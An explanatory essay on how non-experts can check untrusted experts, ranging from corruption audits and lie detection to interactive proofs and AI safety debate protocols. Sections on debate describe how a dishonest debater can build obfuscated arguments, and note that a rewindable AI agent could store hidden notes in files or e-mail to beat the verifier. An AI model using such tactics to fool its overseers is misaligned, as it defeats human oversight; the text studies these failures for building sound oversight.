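People can change their behaviour when they expect a check. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, measured this effect in an experiment with 608 Indonesian villages. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, typically with a grant of about $8,800. The government's audit agency normally inspected about 4% of such projects. After the villages had received their grants, but before building began, Olken had 283 of them, chosen at random by subdistrict, told that the agency would certainly audit them. The other 325 kept the usual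 4% chance.

Engineers dug ten holes at random points in each finished road to estimate how much material it contained. Four short test roads had shown how much material disappears when nobody steals any. Olken then estimated what each road should have cost at local prices and wages, and compared this with what the village said it had spent. In the villages with the usual chance of an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in the villages that expected one. If audits had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time. The statistical evidence was somewhat stronger when Olken included culverts, retaining walls and similar works, but one version of the analysis reduced the gap for the roads alone to less than five percentage points.

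The villages knew for certain that the auditors were coming, so this experiment shows the effect of checking more often rather than the effect of surprise. Olken's own survey did come as a surprise, because nobody told the villagers about it until the surveyors arrived. Ten holes are too few to judge a single road well. If the builders had skimped on one twentieth of it, all ten holes would miss that part about 60% of the time. Ten holes per road are more useful for estimating average losses across hundreds of roads.

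Nearly a fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain, partly because *d* was low even though the auditors inspected every project. They found problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but these were mostly missing receipts and improper tendering, which do not prove theft. The penalty also seems to have mattered. Where the village head faced an election within two years, Olken's estimates suggest that a certain audit would cut the missing share to about 6%. An interactive proof does not depend on deterrence, because even a prover with nothing to lose will almost certainly fail to get a false claim accepted.

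Officials also seem to have cheated where it was hard to see. Even without the threat of an audit, they hardly ever overstated prices, which are easy to look up. Instead they overstated quantities, which an inspector can check only by digging. When they expected an audit, they gave more project jobs to their relatives, and the auditors did not check for family ties. This looks like people learning what the checks cover, though there may be innocent reasons for hiring relatives. Random checks give no protection against faults in things the checker never samples.

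Olken also tried having the villagers do the checking. In some villages, several hundred written invitations raised attendance by about 40% at the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Less of the wage money went missing, but the loss of materials did not change, and the overall effect was small. Olken's explanation is that villagers had a personal reason to watch wages but left it to others to watch the materials. They may also have been unable to judge how much gravel was in a road.

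### Questions nobody has rehearsed

Vrij, Granhag and colleagues report in *Outsmarting the Liars* that people judging from behaviour and speech whether someone is lying are right about 54% of the time. They propose asking questions that a liar will not have expected, because an honest person can consult their memory, while a liar has to make something up on the spot.

In one experiment, interviewers separately questioned pairs of people who said they had eaten lunch together at a restaurant. Some pairs really had, while the others had only agreed on a story. When the questions were predictable, such as what they had done there, comparing the partners' answers distinguished liars from truth-tellers no better than chance. When the interviewers asked where the nearest diners had been sitting, or asked for a sketch of the room, the comparison classified up to 80% of the pairs correctly. However,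 the liars were questioned separately as well as asked unexpected questions, so the experiment cannot show the effect of surprise alone.

In a smaller experiment with no partners to compare, 31 people collected a device from a contact and were then asked to draw the place where they had received it. The contact appeared in the drawings of 12 of the 15 people who told the truth, but only 2 of the 16 who lied about the place.

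Later results have been much less encouraging. Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, tested whether interviewers could use the technique to detect lies as they heard them. Sixty students fetched boxes from across a university campus, another 60 pretended that they had, and ten interviewers judged who was lying.

| Type of question | Correct judgements |
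|---|---|
| Expected | 48% |
| Unexpected, about how they planned the task | 50% |
| Unexpected, about places and times | 65% |

None of these figures was reliably better than chance, though with only 40 interviews for each type, the 65% could reflect a real benefit. The unexpected questions were harder for both honest people and liars, by about the same amount, which is not what the theory predicts. People who read the transcripts afterwards judged better when the questions were unexpected, so the technique may be more useful to someone with time to review the answers than to someone who has to decide during the conversation.

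Other experiments looked for differences in the answers. Bogaard, van der Mark and Meijer (2019), in *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, interviewed 77 students who had planned to install either a virus or a harmless program on a university computer. The liars' answers were as detailed and plausible as the truth-tellers', even when the questions were unexpected. *Unexpected questions in deception detection interviews* reports two studies, with 85 and 84 participants, in which unexpected questions did not widen the gap between liars and truth-tellers. Bogaard and colleagues also show that earlier studies of false intentions had mixed results. In one, liars gave much less detail than truth-tellers when the questions were unexpected, but equal detail when they were expected. In another, questions about planning, which interviewees seldom expect, produced no difference.

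Reviews that pool many studies cover a wider group of methods, known as the *cognitive approach*, which also includes asking people to tell their story backwards. In one such review, the approach was 71% accurate, compared with 56% for ordinary interviews. Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018), in *A critical look at meta‐analytic evidence for the cognitive approach*, objected that the review had mixed people's judgements with statistical classifications. Parkhouse and Ormerod report that when Levine and colleagues separated the two, the statistical methods were right 78% of the time and people 62%. Mac Giolla and Luke (2020), in *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?*, found that people averaged 60% accuracy, or 55% after a correction for bias. Observers who knew which signs to look for reached 76%, compared with 52% for those who did not.

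Surprise probably helps a little, mostly when the listener already knows what a revealing answer looks like. Even the better figures may be somewhat inflated. Neequaye (2025) warns in *Reproducibility in lie detection research* that researchers have a lot of freedom in coding statements for signs of lying, which can lead to false positives.

Liars cannot prepare for a question they have not anticipated, so Vrij and colleagues argue that the technique should be immune to countermeasures. But anyone who has read about the restaurant experiment can anticipate its questions, and can agree on a seating plan with their partner or go and have lunch with them. In the sum-check protocol, by contrast, the liar knows every question the verifier might ask, but not which one it will be. An examiner can get similar protection by publishing 1,000 questions and drawing ten of them at random. A candidate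 who has learned 700 of the answers has just under a 3% chance of knowing all ten.

Refusals are another difficulty. A verifier can reject a prover who does not answer. Vrij and colleagues say "I don't know" should arouse suspicion if the question is about something central to the story. But an honest expert may have to protect another patient's privacy, or think the question has no clear answer. A novice who treated every refusal as an admission would dismiss many good experts.

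The novice also has to think of a question that real experts and impostors would answer differently. *Detecting lies in investigative interviews through the analysis of response latencies* gives the example of asking someone with a suspect identity card whether Venice is the chief town of the region where they live. This works because the interviewer knows that a real resident could answer immediately. A patient doesn't know which questions any real cardiologist could answer immediately, or whether an answer is correct, but can often notice when two answers contradict each other.

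### Susanna and the elders

In a story in the Greek version of the Book of Daniel, such a contradiction exposes two false witnesses. Two elders, who are also judges, find a married woman, Susanna, alone in her garden. They threaten to accuse her of adultery unless she sleeps with them, and she refuses. They then testify that they saw her with a young man under a tree, and the assembly takes their word and condemns her to death. Daniel, who is young and has no rank, has the elders separated and asks each which tree it was. One says a mastic tree and the other says an oak. The assembly frees Susanna and puts the elders to death.

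Daniel needed only a question on which two honest witnesses would agree and two liars probably would not. He did not have to know the right answer, and there wasn't one. If the garden had ten kinds of tree and each elder named one at random, they would agree one time in ten. With three such questions, they would agree on all three only one time in a thousand.

The method is less reliable than this calculation suggests. Two liars may both choose the most obvious tree, and honest witnesses may disagree because they remember poorly or can't tell an oak from a mastic. So a contradiction is good evidence of lying only when an honest witness could hardly have got the answer wrong.

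Daniel only needed the elders to be unable to confer once he had started asking questions. They did not have to be independent in Goldman's sense, and they were not, since they had made up their story together.

### Two provers in separate rooms

In 1988, Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson introduced a formal version of Daniel's method, the *multi-prover interactive proof*. The provers may agree on any strategy beforehand, but they cannot communicate once the verifier begins questioning them. Neither has to be honest and, unlike debaters, they are not opponents.

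Suppose two geographers, Carol and Dave, say that they can colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries have the same colour. The verifier tests them like this:

1. It picks a border at random and asks Carol for the colours of the countries on either side.
2. It tosses a coin to choose one of those two countries, and asks Dave for its colour.
3. It rejects if Carol's two colours are the same, or if Dave's answer differs from hers.

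If the verifier asked only Carol, and only about one border, she could always name two different colours. Dave hears the name of a single country and doesn't know which of its neighbours Carol heard about, so his possible answers amount to a fixed colouring of the whole map. If three colours are not enough for the map, his colouring has the same colour on both sides of at least one border. When the verifier picks that border, Carol must either give the same colour twice, which the verifier notices, or contradict Dave's colouring on at least one of the two countries. The coin toss exposes the disagreement at least half the time.

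With 100 borders, the verifier catches the liars in at least one run out of 200 on average, and the chance that they escape 919 runs is less than 1%. It would be quicker to ask them for the whole colouring and read it. The method is more useful for a graph with 2¹⁰⁰ points and a short rule that determines which points are joined. Nobody could write out a colouring of that graph, but the verifier can still ask about any point by its number.

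A random line in such a graph would almost never be the faulty one, as the detection formula shows. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund solved this problem in 1990, again with arithmetization. They proved that a polynomial-time verifier with separated provers can settle exactly the problems in *NEXP*, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have evidence, possibly exponentially long, that a machine can check in exponential time. If NEXP is larger than PSPACE, as most theorists believe, the theorem, MIP = NEXP, means that a verifier gains a great deal from a second prover, even one who colludes with the first.

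The verifier checks that Carol and Dave agree with each other, and it also checks directly that neighbouring countries have different colours. A patient who asks two cardiologists separately and gets the same diagnosis has made only the first check. The patient may have no equivalent of the second, in which case a mistake that both cardiologists share would go unnoticed.

### Questioning a saved copy

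In late 2019, a team at OpenAI found that human debaters could escape a challenge by being vague. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates about tricky physics problems in which one debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to identify the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

Their method is easiest to see in a debate about primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. She says that three of them are no bigger than 5 and that two are "between 5 and 10". If this range includes 5, her second count is right, since 5 and 7 are prime, but she has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the ranges do not overlap, but her second count is wrong. Whichever part Bob attacks, Alice can say she meant the reading that makes that part true.

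Here Bob could ask what "between" means before he attacks. This was harder in the physics debates, where the debaters did not have enough room to define every term for the judge. One debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. The displacement increases if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but the spill follows only if the term means the ice and the air inside it.

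The team's remedy was to save a copy of each debater whenever the debater makes a statement. Bob can later question the copy of Alice. Barnes and Christiano explain in *Debate update* that this copy does not know which part of her argument he has chosen to attack. He can ask it the same question several times and show the judge any of the answers. If the copy always gives "between" the same meaning, Bob attacks the part of the argument that is false under that meaning. If its answers vary, he shows the judge the contradiction.

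A saved copy does the same job as Dave because it cannot adapt its answers to questions it has not heard. Its answers therefore amount to a fixed record, which may be far longer than any transcript the judge could read. Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, and that it also seemed to help in several practical examples. But the theoretical result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows what to ask.

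Barnes and colleagues also worried that training AI systems this way might be unstable. A debater would need to be unpredictable to its opponent but perfectly predictable to its own copies, even though the opponent may be a copy of the same system. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players. Teammates lose unless they choose the same move, but they have no secret way to agree on one.

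Developers can return an AI model to an earlier state, which makes other protocols possible, but a human expert who has heard an opponent's questions will remember them. Barnes and colleagues proposed a procedure for human debaters, though they had not tested it. There are two teams of two, and one member of each team leaves the room before the other two, Alice and Bob, debate. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, Bob's partner reads only what came before the disputed statement and answers the same question. Alice's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and Alice's team wins if her partner can tell which answer came from Bob's partner. A commenter on the proposal pointed out that a team that expected to lose could make a challenge for no reason and win half the time by guessing.

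A simpler substitute is for experts to write down and date their definitions and predictions before they hear any objections. But a written record covers only the questions someone thought to ask at the time, whereas Bob could ask a saved copy new questions later.

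## When single steps are settled by human judgement

The judge of the prime debate could finish by dividing 15 by 3, but expert work often comes down to a step that no calculation settles. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a researcher who wants to combine all the studies of whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The plan is almost like a computer program, with steps to find the studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep the randomized trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and run the statistics on what is left. But somebody has to judge, separately for each study, whether its flaws are "clear".

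Computer scientists model such a judgement as an *oracle*, which answers a yes-or-no question in a single step. The parties can consult it but can't see how it reaches its answers. It always gives the same answer to the same question, whatever questions came before, which people don't always do. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* accepts that some program must be able to reproduce human judgement, since judgement happens in a brain. But nobody has that program, so a verifier can't evaluate it as a formula.

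### Where the sum-check breaks

Suppose a contract clause has two versions, *x* = 0 or 1, and two kinds of reader, *y* = 0 or 1. A lawyer's verdict O(*x*, *y*) is 1 if version *x* is clear to reader *y*, and 0 if it isn't. The prover claims that the four verdicts add up to 3. The sum-check runs as before until the last step, when the verifier has to work out O(10, 7) alone. The lawyer can't give a verdict here, because there is no version 10 or reader 7.

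The verifier could use the simplest polynomial that passes through the lawyer's four real verdicts. Its value at (10, 7) is

54 × O(0, 0) − 63 × O(0, 1) − 60 × O(1, 0) + 70 × O(1, 1)

All four verdicts affect this number, so the verifier would have to ask for them all, which is the work the protocol is meant to avoid. With 30 variables instead of two, it would need about a billion verdicts. The prover could supply the number, but the verifier would have no way to check it.

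A debate avoids this problem because it works with any yes-or-no test. Nothing in the debate about primes depended on what a prime is. Suppose Alice claims that 300 of 1,024 caffeine studies have clear flaws, and Bob thinks the number is lower. They halve the range as before, and after ten choices one study is left. The judge then asks a methodologist whether that study has clear flaws.

DEBATE = PSPACE therefore *relativizes*, meaning that it stays true whatever oracle all the parties can consult. *Affine Relativization* describes a relativizing statement as one whose truth doesn't change when "computer" means a computer with access to an arbitrary oracle.

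IP = PSPACE does not relativize, meaning that it can fail when the machines may consult an oracle, such as a human judge. Suppose a prover claims that an engineer would call none of a control panel's 2¹⁰⁰ settings dangerous. A machine with polynomial memory and unlimited time can check this by asking the engineer about each setting in turn. A verifier who can ask about only a few thousand will almost certainly miss a single dangerous setting, and a lying prover won't mention it. If the engineer's criterion were a short written formula, the sum-check protocol would settle the claim in 100 rounds. In a debate, the opposing debater names the dangerous setting, and the judge asks the engineer about that one. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) cites a 1994 proof that IP and PSPACE differ with probability 1 when the oracle's answers are random.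 The paper also states that MIP = NEXP, the theorem about separated provers, does not relativize.

### Must a result relativize to be useful?

Chen and colleagues report that the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute considers an interactive proof result relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes. When a person is the judge, developers can ask that person questions but cannot write the person out as a circuit, let alone evaluate the circuit at non-Boolean inputs such as 10 and 7. Guan and colleagues also argue that, because nobody knows what abilities future AI systems will have, a guarantee should hold whatever black boxes those systems can use.

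*Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019) had already offered the requirement as a heuristic, for a reason that concerns the prover rather than the judge. A system that has learned to play Go well on reasonable boards will play badly on a board re-encoded as polynomials. An honest AI prover in a sum-check might fail in the same way, because the questions would be unlike anything in its training.

This is probably too strong as a strict requirement. A relativizing result has to hold for every oracle, including one that answers at random, and people's judgements have patterns. Barbara and colleagues point out that if an oracle is easy to learn, the parties can learn it and then use ordinary proofs. A model trained on a lawyer's past verdicts is a program with known code, so a sum-check can handle it. But the proof is then about the model's verdicts, not the lawyer's. If the two differ on 1% of clauses,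 a dishonest prover will look for a conclusion that depends on those clauses.

The requirement makes most sense for tasks where human judgement is unavoidable and nobody can predict it reliably. It is irrelevant to tasks that involve no human judgement, such as checking a calculation.

### When every answer counts

Without Bob, the verifier may have to ask for most of the judgements. Suppose a lawyer would approve all 10,000 clauses of a contract, and an honest prover can always convince the verifier of this while the verifier asks the lawyer about only *k* of them. Now suppose the lawyer would object to one clause, picked at random, and a dishonest prover behaves exactly as the honest prover did in the first case. The verifier can detect the difference only if it asks about that clause, which happens with probability *k*/10,000. To keep the soundness error down to 1/3, it has to ask about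 at least 6,667 clauses.

Barbara and colleagues proved that, for random oracles, there are tasks of *t* steps, however large *t* is, for which the number of questions the verifier asks must grow in proportion to *t*. Longer conversations don't reduce this number. Neither does limiting a cheating prover's computing power, since imitating an honest prover takes no special power.

The opposite claim is cheap to prove. To show that the lawyer would reject some clause, a prover only has to name it.

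### Computations that survive some wrong answers

Chen and colleagues (July 2026) look for tasks where one prover is enough. They call a computation *ε-robust* if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. For example, suppose a company claims that most of its 10,000 complaints are about delivery, and a careful clerk would put 7,000 in that category. If 1,999 of the clerk's answers changed, most complaints would still be classed as delivery complaints, so the conclusion is robust to errors in just under 20% of the answers.

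One of their protocols works like this:

1. The prover goes through the whole task and records every question to the oracle and every answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short code computed from the record, so that it cannot alter the record later without breaking the cryptography.
3. It proves that the recorded answers lead to the claimed conclusion. The answers are now just data, so ordinary proof methods work.
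4. The verifier picks entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts those questions to the oracle.

If the conclusion is false, at least 2,000 of the recorded answers must be wrong, because fewer errors could not have reversed it. By the detection formula, 62 random checks have less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing all the wrong answers. The verifier therefore needs 62 of the clerk's judgements instead of 10,000, and does not need a second prover.

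Later questions may depend on earlier answers, as when a doctor decides what to ask next, so changing one answer can change the questions that follow. Chen and colleagues count a later answer as wrong only if it is wrong for the question actually reached. They also have a version without the cryptographic code, which resists provers with unlimited computing power but needs more checks when the questions come in many layers.

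### Oracles with algebraic structure

The other condition is that the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree and the parties may ask for its value at any point. The verifier then needs to ask only one question, even if a single wrong answer would reverse the conclusion.

Suppose the oracle squares numbers, and the computation uses its answers for 3 and 5. The prover describes the two questions by the line *G*(*u*) = 3 + 2*u*, which is 3 at *u* = 0 and 5 at *u* = 1. The correct answers are then given by *F*(*u*) = 9 + 12*u* + 4*u*². A lying prover who wants the second answer to be 26 instead of 25 could commit to 9 + 13*u* + 4*u*². The verifier picks a random point, say *u* = 10, where the question is 23, and asks the oracle to square it. Modulo 101, the oracle returns 24, but the prover's polynomial gives 34. As in the sum-check, the false polynomial agrees with the true one at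 very few points, so a lie rarely goes undetected.

But 23 was not one of the original questions. An oracle that squares numbers can still answer it, whereas a lawyer can't judge version 10 of a clause. Chen and colleagues have databases in mind, since anyone can turn a table of answers into a low-degree polynomial, though someone trustworthy still has to hold the whole table and compute the extra values. They describe this protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple model could learn. Such oracles might come closer to human judgement.

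### Rewinding the prover

In October 2026, Guan and colleagues replaced the cryptographic code with a saved state, much like the saved copy of Alice in cross-examination. In a *rewindable interactive proof*, the verifier can return the prover to an earlier point in the conversation and continue from there.

Suppose the verifier wants to read entries 17 and 5,204 of the prover's record. Once the record is fixed, the verifier saves the prover's state and asks for entry 17. It then restores the saved state and asks for entry 5,204. If it asked for both entries in turn without restoring the state, a dishonest prover could choose its second answer to fit the first. The restored prover can't do this because it has no trace of the earlier question.

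The protocol holds against provers of unlimited computing power, provided the verifier can rewind them. It also requires less robustness. Chen and colleagues require a computation to be robust on every input, while Guan and colleagues require it only on the input in question. A majority vote meets the weaker requirement on a batch that splits 7,000 to 3,000, but not on one that splits 5,001 to 4,999.

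| Arrangement | What the verifier relies on | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | A debater who can and will expose the false step | 1 |
| One prover, any task | Nothing further | In the worst case, a fixed share of all of them |
| One prover, robust task | Cryptography | About 1/ε |
| One prover, low-degree oracle | Cryptography, and an oracle that answers at extra points | 1 |
| One rewindable prover, robust task | A prover that keeps nothing after a rewind | About 1/ε |

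The counts leave out constant factors and the extra checks needed for a smaller soundness error.

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small image classifier that predicts a digit from six of its pixels and is correct for 59.4% of random selections. The computation ran the classifier on many such selections from one image and checked whether most of its predictions matched a given digit. The number of predictions ranged from 256 to 2²⁶, about 67 million. The verifier needed a median of about 76 questions across that range, with a soundness error of less than one in a trillion.

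The figure stayed nearly constant because robustness did too. Reversing the result required changing roughly 31% of the guesses, whether there were hundreds or millions of them. The verifier was slower than running the computation until there were about seven million guesses. At the largest size, the verifier took an eighth as long as the computation, while the prover took about 60 times as long. These timings treat each guess as a quick table lookup. If every answer took a lawyer ten minutes, the number of questions would matter far more.

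Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the test was easy. They picked 50 images whose results were already robust. The verifier also doesn't need a prover for a simple majority, since it could sample about as many guesses itself and see which answer is more common. The same is true of the delivery complaints. A prover becomes useful when the computation does something more complicated with the answers, or uses them to choose later questions, and the experiment did neither.

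Soundness also fails if a cheating prover can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't rewind. An AI agent with access to files or e-mail could save a note about the first question. A human expert can't be rewound, so the written record in Chen and colleagues' protocol is the closer model for people.

### Which expert claims are robust?

Chen and colleagues think it natural to assume robustness where people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that one mistake could reverse would not mean much. This is a good reason to want robust conclusions, but many important ones are fragile. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted New York laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed these laws didn't notice, and a reader who checked 44 random phrases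 of such a law would probably have approved it too.

If the caffeine review covers 400 studies of similar size, and its conclusion would survive wrong decisions about any 40 of them, then 44 random checks give a novice 99% confidence that the recorded decisions support it. If one huge trial outweighs all the others, a single wrong decision about that trial could reverse the result, but the novice can ask a methodologist about it directly. Claims are difficult to check when they depend on one step among thousands and nobody has identified that step.

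Chen and colleagues suggest making fragile tasks robust through redundancy, such as by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This guards against careless mistakes, but with simple repetition a verifier still needs many checks to catch a liar. Suppose a conclusion depends on every one of 100 judgements, and 21 people make each of them. A liar can reverse the conclusion by falsifying 11 answers to a single question, out of 2,100 answers in total. A verifier would need more than 700 random checks to have a 99% chance of finding one of them, whereas putting each original question to one person would take only 100 checks. Chen and colleagues leave open how to make redundancy precise and which real tasks are robust.

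A novice can sometimes settle for a weaker but more robust claim. One unclear clause makes "every clause is clear" false, but a few errors won't change the verdict on "at least 95% of the clauses are clear" if the true figure is 99%. Whether the weaker claim is useful depends on how much harm an unclear clause could do.

The novice also has to know that the claim is robust, and can often rely only on an expert's assurance that it is. In the MNIST test, Guan and colleagues could count exactly how many guesses would have to change. To do the same for a diagnosis, the novice would need to know how the cardiologist gets from the individual findings to the conclusion. The protocols are designed for a verifier who knows this, but most patients don't. Chen and colleagues list the case where the verifier has no description of the computation as an open problem.

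## Honest experts who cannot find the flaw

A judge who relies on Bob to expose Alice's false claims is making three assumptions about the debaters, and any one of them can fail while the others hold:

- At least one debater is honest.
- The two are equally able.
- The honest debater can work out the reply that wins.

*Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the assumption of one honest prover to work by Feige and colleagues in 1988 and 1997. This assumption lets a weak computer hand a long calculation to two powerful servers. *Specular* (2022) explains that if the servers agree, the weak computer accepts their answer immediately. If they disagree, it searches the calculation, much as Bob searches Alice's prime counts, until it reaches a single step that it can run itself. So if both servers give the same wrong answer, the weak computer accepts it without checking any of the steps.

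Irving and colleagues assign the roles of honest debater and liar only in their experiments. In the game itself, both debaters choose what to defend, and the researchers hope they will choose the truth because it wins. This incentive disappears if the honest side cannot find the winning reply.

If Alice is much more capable than Bob, she could tell lies that he can't refute. Even if they are evenly matched, both may be unable to find the refutation. Suppose they debate how many primes there are up to 10¹⁰⁰. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take around 10⁵⁰ steps, so neither debater can tell which of two counts is wrong. Both should then admit that they don't know, and Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward a debater who shows that this ignorance is justified. It is worse if both debaters know that Alice's conclusion is false but Bob still can't show where her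 argument goes wrong.

### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano encountered this case in the debates about physics problems that led them to invent cross-examination. The debaters knew a good deal of physics and the judges knew little. The first judges, hired online, were often inattentive, so the team began accepting only applicants who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

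Under the team's rules, a debater could give up a small part of their score to choose which claim to examine next. Barnes explained the reason in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is will reach it and win back the points they gave up, while a dishonest one will keep losing points without finding a mistake.

This works only if the honest debater knows where the mistake is. The team found that dishonest debaters could often keep them from knowing. In arguments about melting icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, each time the argument was split in the early stages, it was unclear which part contained the error. There seemed to be no way to find it except to check every claim.

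Barnes and Christiano call such arguments *obfuscated*. An obfuscated argument meets four conditions:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
- A small number of faulty steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument has so many steps that a simple search is unlikely to find a faulty one.
- Neither debater knows where the faulty steps are, so the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

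They also give a recipe. Suppose Alice wants to defend the claim that there are seven primes up to 16. She picks a statement that neither debater can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false, such as "the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is even". She then makes two claims:

1. The digit is even.
2. If the digit is even, there are seven primes up to 16.

In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if the digit is odd, only claim 1 is false, and if it is even, only claim 2 is false. Bob knows that exactly one claim is false, but he can only guess which. Using slightly more complicated "if" statements, Alice can split each claim again so that a false claim always produces exactly one false part and a true claim produces none. After 20 rounds, Alice has written only 40 claims, but there are about a million claims where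 the debate could have ended, only one of which is false.

No judge would take claim 2 seriously, because the digits of π have nothing to do with the number of primes up to 16. The recipe therefore requires statements that are relevant to the question and sound like something an honest debater would say.

The evidence that people can do this reliably is fairly thin. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown it by experiment. They had written a number of these arguments and judged from reading them that a debater could get good at producing them with practice. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) write in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work, which makes the finding sound firmer than Barnes did.

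### A number nobody can factor

The difficulty of finding the flaw is easier to see in cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a security company made by multiplying two large primes, which it kept secret. Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself.

Bob says that RSA-2048 has factors other than 1 and itself. He can prove this without finding them, because tests such as Rabin's can show that a number is composite without revealing its factors. A simpler test illustrates how. If *n* is an odd prime, 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. But 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15, so 15 is not prime. The calculation doesn't use the factors 3 and 5. Bob runs his test on RSA-2048 and adds a proof that the test never gives the result "composite" for a prime.

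Alice says that the number has no such factors. She picks a number X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

Alice chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, the two claims are equally likely to be true. Bob knows that at least one is false, but he can't tell which. If he could always tell which side of a number had a factor, he could factor RSA-2048 by halving the range at most about 1,024 times. If he guesses, the debate will almost certainly end at a number that does not divide RSA-2048, and the judge will rule for Alice.

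The public record for factoring such numbers is 896 bits, or 270 digits. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives that number's two 135-digit factors, which Weis found with the AI model Claude on 19 September 2026. This was the second record in 16 days, but Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, considers RSA-2048 still out of reach of non-quantum computers. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* estimated on 1 December that the best known non-quantum method would need about 35 billion times as much work for RSA-2048 as for the record. Nobody has proved that factoring must be this hard, and a fast method would let Bob win this debate.

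Barnes and Christiano consider the example too easy and do not think it would defeat a real debate. Bob can point out that his argument is very different from Alice's. The proof behind a primality test is short enough to read, so if Alice can't find a mistake in it, there probably isn't one. Bob's failure to find a factor is not evidence that there isn't one, because nobody else can find one either. A judge who understood this could refuse to accept arguments like Alice's. The physics arguments had no such obvious distinguishing feature. Even with proofs, a failure to find mistakes can mislead. Mathematicians accepted Kempe's flawed proof about map colouring for eleven years.

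### Why the judge cannot tell

Suppose instead that Alice gives a long, correct argument and Bob is the liar. He says that the argument must contain a mistake but is too complicated for him to find it. An honest Bob would say the same about an obfuscated argument, so in both cases the judge hears one debater say that a complicated argument is probably sound and the other say that it probably isn't.

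Checking a few steps hardly helps, since random spot-checks will almost certainly miss a single faulty step among a million.

A fixed rule for such cases doesn't solve the problem either. If the judge rules for Alice whenever Bob can't name a faulty step, obfuscated arguments win and the debate loses soundness. If the judge rules for Bob, he can defeat any long argument by insisting that it is wrong somewhere, and the debate loses completeness.

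Alice could resolve the difficulty by convincing the judge that Bob would have found any mistake. But that may be false, or she may not know whether it is true. She may also know it only from long experience with similar arguments, which she can't pass on to the judge.

Barnes and Christiano looked for other signs that an argument is obfuscated. Obfuscated arguments are long, and one bad step can ruin them, but the same could be true of the honest arguments in the physics debates. Two of the honest arguments already had around 30 claims each when less than half of the argument was written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a final claim to side with the honest debater on it.

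Another possible sign of an obfuscated argument is that nobody came to believe its conclusion because of it. But honest debaters also give arguments that differ from their own reasoning. They may have reached the answer through a shortcut that the judge has no reason to trust, and then have to build a longer argument without it.

One reader suggested that Bob start a second debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that Bob's reasons might be impossible to defend. For example, after solving many physics problems, he may feel that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean, without being able to say why.

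### The limit of MA

DEBATE = PSPACE assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano never expected real debaters to have that, but they hoped that a debater with good shortcuts could navigate an argument far too long to write out. They now consider that hope too optimistic. They conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, a judge can trust only claims in MA.

MA stands for Merlin–Arthur, after Babai's prover and verifier. Merlin sends a single written proof of polynomial length. Arthur checks it in polynomial time and may toss coins, but can't ask questions. The limits on error are the same as for an interactive proof. Without the coins and the errors they allow, this would be NP, and many theorists suspect the two classes are equal. So the judge learns little more than a single prover could establish in writing.

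The reasoning is roughly that the judge can count on Bob to find a faulty step only if Bob can read the whole argument or faulty steps are so common that a random search will find one. But if Bob can read the whole argument in polynomial time, Alice could have written it out and Arthur could have checked it. Barnes and Christiano present this as an analogy from complexity theory, and it is not a theorem about every possible debate.

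Bob is still useful to a novice within this limit. If Alice writes a thousand-page report, Bob can spend a month reading it and then show the judge one bad paragraph.

The judge loses help with arguments that are too long for the experts themselves to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* analyses debates that begin with an expert's short argument and expand only the part in dispute. Suppose Alice solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 simpler steps to explain to a layperson, so the full explanation has a million steps. If Bob can spot the faulty step in Alice's solution, she only has to write out her own 1,000 steps and the 1,000 that explain the step he picks. If he can't, they may have to go through all million.

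### Expertise without a short argument

Many experts may be unable to produce the full explanation. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they could defend in a reasonable time with an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Experts have concepts that shorten their reasoning, and they often trust a concept because it has worked before, without being able to derive it from anything simpler.

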